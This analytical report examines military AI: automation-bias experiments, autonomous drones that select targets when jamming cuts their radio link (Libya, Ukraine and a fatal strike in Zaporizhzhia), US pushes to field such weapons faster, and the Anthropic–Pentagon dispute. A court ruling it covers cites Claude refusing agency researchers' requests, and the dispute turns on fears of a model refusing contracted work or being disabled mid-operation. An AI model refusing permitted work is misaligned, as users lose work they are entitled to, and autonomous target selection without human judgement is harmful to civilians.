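Australian researchers studied a faster decision, in which the AI only labelled what was on the screen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner covering a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 short films of a stranger who took out either a weapon or something harmless, and could fire by clicking a mouse. Some films had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

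The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the trainees hadn't needed labels because the films were too clear, so they blurred the films for the last 27 trainees and again found no significant effect. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate effect.

The object the stranger held mattered much more. In one set of films it was either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees had an estimated chance of deciding correctly of about 94% for the rifle and 32% for the camera, according to the researchers' statistical model. In the blurred films, the camera figure fell to about 20%. Trainees did not defer to the machine, but they usually shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. The paper describes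 the trainees as hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Most trainees felt they had decided correctly, even when they were wrong.

*Robots in the moral loop* is a field study of advice in a military moral dilemma. No participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies, because people may not notice when they defer.

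On the newest evidence, trained people seem less likely to defer to a machine than Holbrook's volunteers were, at least when they can check its advice themselves. These experiments don't show how trained people would respond to the most recent AI models, because the researchers scripted the robot's answers, the aircraft advice and the Australian labels. No participant faced an assistant that could answer an officer's objections with a persuasive argument.

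### Remedies

The most obvious remedy, having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer, is useful only if something happens when the two conflict. Holbrook's participants judged first, and most still reversed when the robot disagreed. If a reviewer spots 70 of the 100 wrong targets and every conflict goes to a second person who has seen neither answer, the outcome no longer depends on the first reviewer's later doubts.

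Even the first judgement may not stay independent for long. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used the same model for six months may have learned its mistakes, and would then make them even before seeing its answer. Armies could check for this by regularly testing reviewers on cases the model is known to get wrong.

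Holbrook and colleagues point to a related remedy, "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a system's advice. The system may make them wait and think first, or show its answer only on request. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals. It is not known whether they would work for an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike.

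The cadets' results make training look promising, but the nine-country survey suggests a risk. If people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing, a half-day course could make officers rely on it more. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Giving officers the aircraft task before and after their training would be an easy way to test it. Practice at the task itself may be as valuable as lessons about AI, since people who were good at recognising aircraft changed their answers less often.

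Both the cadets and the wider public also switched more often when told that the adviser was well tested. In these experiments, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a label such as "extensively tested" made people more likely to accept bad advice as well as good. An army should attach such a label only if the tests match the conditions in which officers will use the system. A warning about one particular target may be more useful to a reviewer than a label for the whole system.

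Explanations had the clearest effect on the Israeli participants. When the researchers gave them more detail about the basis for a recommendation, the gap between software and human analysts disappeared. According to the abstract, these participants also evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be a gain, but a persuasive explanation could also lead people to approve a bad target. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. For a truck at the edge of a village, the system should probably show the officer the picture and its date, so that the officer can look for launch tubes, rather than list reasons why the truck resembles a launcher.

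Better software only partly solves the problem, because people check a reliable machine less. Another review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the invented example, if better software cut the wrong recommendations from 100 to 50, but the reviewer followed it in 90% of cases instead of 60%, about 46 wrong targets would get through. That is fewer than the 72 with the worse software, but more than the 30 that an independent reviewer would have missed with it.

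### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments with online volunteers can show that an effect exists and what causes it. Because Holbrook's robot disagreed at random, the fall in accuracy must have come from how people responded to it. Large groups also let researchers compare many versions of the same advice, which commanders could not do during a war.

The exact rates may not carry over to real operations. The volunteers who earned $4.50 for the session had no training in the task and answered to no one, and the victims were imaginary. The military participants were better trained, but their stakes were also imaginary, and they knew that researchers were studying their choices. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, or the stress might make it harder to resist confident advice.

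None of the volunteers had to review a hundred targets a day under a superior who counted approvals. If, as some officers said, the Israeli army gave them blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists, an officer who accepted a name without checking it may have been following orders rather than trusting the software. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction. If procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, and teaching individual officers about bias will not correct the problem.

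Software can also restrict a reviewer's choice before the review begins. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that filters out the alternatives and presents a single "best" target, so the officer never sees the other options and cannot weigh them. Experiments that offer one recommendation at a time do not test the effect of this filtering. If the software has filtered out a launcher in open country and shows only the one beside a house, even a very sceptical reviewer may not know that there was a safer choice.

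Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is a more serious problem than automation bias. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software removes much of that limit. A reviewer could reject every mistaken recommendation and still approve far more destruction than before, all of it lawful. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest, among other responses, presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that a high-value target would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

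Planting known civilians among the targets could test individual reviewers, and it could also help an armed force measure deference to the software in a realistic exercise. Trained staff would work for several days with their usual screens, workload and deadlines. Half would see the software's recommendation before judging the evidence, and half would judge the evidence first. The difference in their mistakes would show how far the recommendation had swayed them. The exercise would not reproduce the stakes of war, because no one would be in danger, but it would include the fatigue and pressure that a 12-minute survey leaves out.

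## Drones that finish attacks without a radio link in Libya and Ukraine

The cadets and officers in these experiments could reject a machine's advice, but a drone pilot whose radio link fails can no longer control the attack. The outcome then depends on what the drone can do alone.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A pilot flies a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera and sending commands. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise. Armies often put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail as the drone approaches its target, when it is low over the ground and far from the pilot. The drone must then break off the attack or finish it by itself.

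Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Autonomy is one of several responses to jamming. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and in 2025 it began to link drones into networks that relay one another's signals. Ukraine has put more effort into onboard software. A drone that needs no link also doesn't reveal where its operator is.

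The simplest of these drones follow a target that the pilot has already chosen. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. When Ukraine's defence ministry tested such drones in September 2026, they had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without help from the pilot. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the pilot's judgement would still be recent when the warhead exploded.

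A bigger step is to let the drone choose its target from a group that a person has selected, such as the aircraft on one airfield. In American terms, the drone is still semi-autonomous if the group is specific enough. The biggest step is to send the drone to search an area for anything in a category it was trained to recognise, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

Jamming pushes armies from remotely piloted drones to drones that can follow a chosen target, and then to drones that search for targets by themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that an army launches 100 drones. Thirty keep their radio link throughout, 40 lose it on the final approach, and 30 lose it before the pilot has found a target. Half of the drones that complete an attack hit something. With no autonomy, there are 15 hits. If the drones can follow a chosen target, there are 35, and a person has still chosen every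 target. Letting the remaining 30 drones search for targets by themselves adds at most 15 more hits.

If the enemy jams further out, so that only ten drones lose their link on the final approach and 60 lose it earlier, software that follows a target a person has chosen raises the number of hits only from 15 to 20. Software that searches for targets on its own could add as many as 30 more hits, so the army now has a much stronger reason to let the software choose.

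### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. It became famous through a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The panel described a 2020 offensive in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link.

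This doesn't establish that a machine chose and killed anybody. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which target, and a drone that can attack without a radio link may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not state with certainty that such weapons had killed people. The panel's account of the fighting drew partly on confidential military sources and social media commentary, which outsiders cannot easily check.

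The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the drone, denied this, saying that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, The EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it, insisting that people gave the final order. But he acknowledged that Turkey had the technology to field a drone that attacked autonomously, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

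*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the Red Cross casebook, reproduces an article in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more cautious, which seems right. He replied that the drone could work that way, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

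Libya is also a weak example of jamming causing autonomy, because the jamming that the panel describes in its account of the offensive was done by the side that used the Kargu-2. That side disabled Haftar's drones with Turkish equipment.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could still adjust its flight path, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. That would place the operation between remote control and full autonomy.

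The attack certainly happened, but less is certain about the software. It is unclear from the account how many drones lost their signal, and whether any of those then struck an aircraft that the operator would not have chosen.

This degree of autonomy was fairly safe for civilians because the targets were bombers parked on a military airfield. Few civilian objects there look like a bomber. Parked bombers are also still in place after a drone loses its link, whereas tanks can scatter in 20 minutes.

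### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven drone with a 2.9 kg warhead. The main claim Ukraine's military intelligence directorate made about it in June 2025 was that it can search for and select targets by itself (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). That ability would put the V2U on the highest step.

There is fairly good physical evidence that the V2U has hardware suitable for choosing its own targets. Investigators have recovered several containing a camera, a Jetson Orin computer module made by the American company Nvidia, and a solid-state drive. Ukrainian intelligence suggested that the drone navigates under jamming by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. But the hardware does not prove that the drone chose its target in a given attack. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence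 details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), a pilot can also fly it manually through a mobile-phone network, and those found in Ukraine carried a Ukrainian SIM card. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautioned that the drone could identify and attack forces by itself only if its developers had trained the software effectively.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us, said that seven of these drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He said the drones flew in a circle before diving and used colours painted on their wings to identify one another.

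If the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, Long War Journal gives two possible explanations. The software may be unable to tell military from civilian targets reliably, or its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. Better recognition would help only with the first problem. Beskrestnov also said that Russia was launching up to 50 V2Us a day and training their software in the process, so people near the front may have been exposed to a weapon that was still in development.

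### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when about six small Russian drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised by Hindustan Times, one drone's software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded against the wall of an apartment building, close to people who had taken shelter. Three people died: two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, early reports counted two dead and nine injured.

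International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reported that Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected autonomous guidance because the wreckage contained Nvidia minicomputers but no communication antennas. Investigators found Jetson Orins, the same type of minicomputer as in the V2U, in two of the drones. The minicomputers were unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain pictures and the code that specified which objects to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, but missing antennas and readable code are far stronger evidence than anything published about the Kargu-2.

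The software may have worked as its makers intended. People chose the place and trained the drone to recognise a type of object, so this attack had limits on both area and target. Neither limit protected the people in the apartment building, because somebody had aimed the drone at fuel tanks in a city. The software could hardly have determined whether the petrol station served any military use. A piloted drone might have missed too, but its pilot could have seen the people and turned it away.

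If Russia encrypts the next module, investigators may not be able to tell who or what chose the target. Kallenborn made a similar point about Libya, where a Kargu-2 attacking by itself would have looked the same as one with an operator.

### How often the drones hit

The few published figures come from interested parties. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that adds a camera and target lock to another maker's drone. It claims the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost. If that is true, the cost of each hit falls by at least 40% (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6), and perhaps by nearly 80%. Even a 40% saving would be a strong reason to buy the module. But the improvement depends on how well pilots did without it, and novices under heavy jamming would gain much more than experts with a good link.

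Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The increase could come from better software or from more drones.

A hit rate doesn't measure the risk to civilians, because a strike on the wrong lorry can still count as a hit. For a drone that follows a chosen vehicle, an army would need to know how often its lock shifts to something else. For one that searches for targets unaided, the more useful figure is how many civilian objects it attacks per hour over a given kind of ground. Neither figure appears to be public for any of these drones.

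### Human approval and the Army of Robots

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. This describes a pilot who picks one vehicle and lets the software follow it. Taken literally, it would also cover an officer who launches a drone to search for targets by itself, since she has also decided to use AI guidance. A clearer rule would require a person to choose the specific target or group of targets.

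Even when a pilot chooses the target, the software may detect it first. One person quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") said that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and mark it with a small square when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who approves the target without being able to make out what is inside the square adds little judgement of their own.

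Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. The near-term aim was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate aim was full autonomy. But Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that in his subjective opinion humanity was losing control of AI in warfare, in an interview described in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*.

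In September 2026, Fedorov announced the Army of Robots, a private initiative to invest in companies, develop machines and test them with troops. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault without infantry to succeed within 12, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026) reported that he saw no time for research before the first deadline, so he would start with companies that had already tested their weapons and shown some market demand for them.

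Fedorov's "Army of Robots" initiative may leave people to choose whom to kill. In the promotional video, people control the robots from a safe distance. Nearly all of Ukraine's current ground robots have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink, and they carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026. Dovhaniuk reports in *Mykhailo Fedorov launches the “Army of Robots”* that Fedorov's list of tasks also includes clearing mines. But Fedorov also plans to invest in AI strike drones and missiles. If Russia found a way to block Starlink, robots that depend on it would face the same pressure towards autonomy.

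### The defender's case and the danger to towns

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its drone pilots are prime targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, and that similar pressure in Russia's Kursk region contributed to a Ukrainian withdrawal. Front-line units have 50% to 60% of the troops they should have. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days, so even a minor shrapnel wound can lead to the loss of a leg. Officials credited drones with more than 80% of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. If an army in this position programmed its drones to abort attacks whenever the radio link failed, it would lose much of its firepower, and more soldiers and ground as a result.

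This is a strong case for letting drones follow targets that pilots have chosen. It is a weaker case for letting them search for targets on their own, because some of these lives can be saved by moving operators to safety while leaving the decision with them. In late 2025, Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safe locations. Remote control needs a working link, however, so the argument for autonomy still applies where jamming is heaviest.

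The opposing worry is that a rule relaxed for an empty trench line will later be relaxed elsewhere. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside altogether. The attack on Zaporizhzhia shows that a cheap drone with this software can reach a city, but not that rules loosened gradually, since Russia had been striking Ukrainian cities with other weapons for years. Gradual loosening seems more likely in an army that starts with good intentions. Once drones that search for targets on their own work at the front, a commander will want to use them against enemy pilots hiding in a village 10 km behind it.

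### Whether limits could answer both

Limits on area and target type, like those the Red Cross proposes, could address much of both arguments. Pilots could use target lock anywhere that an ordinary piloted strike would be lawful. Drones could search on their own only for objects such as tanks and howitzers, and only inside a strip along the front. A strip 5 km deep would exclude a petrol station 14 km from the front. Officers would first have to check the strip for civilians, because some villagers stay behind, and permission for each strip should expire after a few hours.

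These limits would make the defender's job harder. Both armies drive civilian vehicles, so a drone restricted to tanks and howitzers would ignore many real military targets. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would also exclude infantry on foot, although a robot under an operator's control could still shoot at them. Pilots would have to find these targets themselves, using a cable or relay if radio failed. That seems acceptable, because the software cannot tell who a pickup belongs to.

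The limits would also have to work under jamming, which may have caused two Ukrainian drones to hit the oil facility in Latvia. Designers could make the drone attack only if satellite positioning or terrain matching confirmed that it was inside the strip. The enemy could then stop some attacks by interfering with navigation, and commanders under pressure would want to switch the check off. Requiring a senior officer's signature to switch it off would at least make one person responsible for what the drone hit.

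Russia may ignore limits on autonomous drones, so Zaporizhzhia would be no safer if Ukraine adopted them. But Ukraine could still limit its own drones and keep most of what autonomy offers its soldiers, because the losses it most needs to prevent happen at or near the front.

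## The American push to field autonomous weapons quickly and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's first large programme for autonomous drones, Replicator, was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, whereas Ukraine wants such drones because it is short of soldiers and jammers cut its radio links. Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, announced Replicator that August. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other machines in service within 18 to 24 months. She also said the Pentagon would keep to its responsible approach to AI, and the directive continued to apply.

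By the two-year deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of machines instead of thousands, and it handed the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. Press reports attributed the shortfall to unreliable equipment, high prices and slow production. If those reports were right, quicker approvals would not have helped much. One of the first purchases was the Switchblade 600. Its operator selects the target, so at least that part of the programme did not need the directive's senior review.

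In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered about half the staff cut from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The order left 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had created the director's post in 1983 to get a view independent of the military services that buy the weapons. The services still test the weapons they want to buy, but fewer outsiders now check their results.

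### Faster adoption and faster targets

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slowing the adoption of AI. It tells the security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and gives them 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can get new models quickly from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

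The memorandum calls for rigorous testing of security and function, and for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard test methods, and had to develop a course that covers the limitations of current AI. The tests must establish qualities such as reliability, availability and interoperability, but nobody has to measure how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers, or whether its operator can tell when it does. The memorandum mentions harm to civilians once, as something that AI can help to minimise, and doesn't mention the legal review of new weapons.

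The network of targeting agents that the Pentagon announced the same month is meant to work very fast. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) notes persisting concerns about how the military will govern such agents. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of each decision but didn't specify how long a commander should spend on a target or what evidence she should see. The directive's requirements for realistic testing may not apply to these agents. The staff in Minab had plenty of targets but lacked a recent picture of one building and the time to look at it, and more options within seconds would not have supplied either.

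### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers similar to those of a military service. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team called Project Agincourt will prepare it over the next year. Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team. The target date is 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal year 2028, but Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation.

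Hegseth wants soldiers to work directly with entrepreneurs to change their weapons in fast cycles, and he wants money and decisions moved closer to front-line units. This could help civilians. If a munition kept mistaking lorries carrying pipes for rocket launchers, the soldiers who noticed could tell its makers the same day. But a unit that receives new software every week will have trouble repeating the tests that the directive requires after each change.

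Vincent's account of the speech contains nothing about testing, legal review or human judgement. The documents that set up the command may cover them, and the directive binds the command in any case. But the people now designing the command will decide whether its testers can delay a weapon or only comment on it.

### Recording the risk of inaction

Drones have recently appeared more often over American bases, sometimes reportedly in coordinated swarms, and officers have complained for years about how long it takes to get permission to stop them. In a memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

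The memo was a corrected copy of earlier guidance. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, military organisations must still send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, but now through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new copy also drops a line about this deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review. The review itself may still take place, since Hegseth may only have been correcting who does the work. The Pentagon did not explain the change. Vincent reports no instruction about how operators should exercise judgement.

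The reporting rule matters more than the edit. Suppose a military base is to get an automatic anti-drone gun 400 metres from a housing estate, and a reviewer asks for two more weeks to work out where missed rounds will land. Her request is reported to the task force as a risk. If she approves the gun at once, nobody has to report anything, although the risk to residents may be greater. A fairer rule would require a record of both risks and who accepted each.

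### What speed gains and what testing supplies

The White House says that America's competitors are developing and using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. If so, the United States might lose a war by fielding its own weapons more slowly and carefully than its enemy, and a defeat would do little to protect civilians.

Large numbers of cheap drones also change the cost of fighting. A hypothetical attack by 1,000 drones at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. Shooting them all down with $1 million missiles would cost $1 billion, even if none missed. The defender therefore needs cheap interceptors too, but can't easily find 1,000 pilots to fly them. Hegseth also concludes from Ukraine that the ability to adapt wins wars, rather than any single type of drone. A drone that spent three years in testing may have passed every test against jammers the enemy no longer uses,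 so slow testing can make a weapon less reliable.

Against this, testing produces the figures that a commander needs. Take the captain whose munition searches 5 km² of farmland containing ten civilian lorries. Her estimate of 0.2 false matches relied on an error rate of 2%, and somebody had to find that out. If testers show the munition *n* civilian lorries and it makes no mistakes, the highest error rate *p* that they can't rule out with 95% confidence is given by:

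(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To rule out an error rate above 2%, testers need about 150 trials without an error. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If the programme is rushed and stops after 30 trials without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%, and the captain should expect up to 0.95 false matches in her 5 km². At that rate, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63%, compared with 18% at a rate of 2%. Her screen and the box she draws on the map would look the same at either rate, and she might well feel more confident after hearing that the munition never failed a test.

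The calculation generously assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the battlefield. But a munition with 30 clean trials might be quite safe to use at sea, or over a stretch of desert where an aircraft has just confirmed that there are no civilians, so the calculation doesn't show that every weapon needs years of testing. The Pentagon could field weapons early under tight limits and relax the limits as the number of trials grows. The orders described above neither require nor forbid this.

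### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

Anthropic, a software company, makes Claude, a large language model (a general-purpose AI system trained on text). In 2026, the company's knowledge of its own product became the subject of a public dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The fullest public account of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

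In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its limits but kept two of them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objection in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He argued that Claude could not currently carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said he based his proposals on knowledge of how these models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The objection about reliability could lapse as models improve, but Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that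 removing the limits on Claude's use would contradict the values on which its founders had built the company.

The Pentagon argued that only the law, and not a supplier's opinion, could limit what it did with Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Even so, a commander under fire can't wait for a company to answer a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Joel Thayer (2026) makes the argument more generally. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business,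 but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

The two arguments are compatible, because Claude may be too unreliable to choose targets and the government may still be entitled to make that decision. The holder of Michael's post is one of the three officials who conduct the directive's senior review before development. If Anthropic was right about Claude and these officials did their work properly, a weapon that let Claude choose its targets would fail the review, regardless of the contract's terms. The contract would matter if the weapon were exempt, if the Deputy Secretary waived the review, or if the tests were too short to reveal the problem. Pressure to field weapons quickly makes waivers and short tests more likely.

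### The blacklisting

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin pointed out in the order, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth issued formal decisions under two laws. In a memo supporting them, Michael cited the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are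 very close here."

The military kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. This suggests that Claude was hard to replace, which partly supports the complaint about depending on one supplier. It doesn't prove that the stated fears were false, since Trump had allowed six months to phase Claude out.

### Two courts and one model

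Lin blocked the government's actions provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings are hard to interpret. The evidence also showed that once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see users' requests, change the model or shut it down. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not rule that it must accept Anthropic's limits.

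The case under the other law went before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

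The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also requires malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

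The judges read some of the same facts differently. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin discounted because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates. Lin wrote in the order that an update requires installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests first. Testing would probably reveal refusals of common tasks, but it might miss a refusal of a rare task in the middle of a battle.

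At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are a fair reason for the Pentagon to be wary of relying on Claude. They are also a good reason not to let Claude choose targets, as Anthropic had argued, and they would apply equally to a rival's model.

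Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business.

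Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He complained that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account, so he may have been referring to Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers. He also said that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities".

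### The terms for other suppliers

NSPM-11 extends the principle to the whole industry. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's AI policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the President's advisers within 30 days. The policy requires, among other things, that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval.

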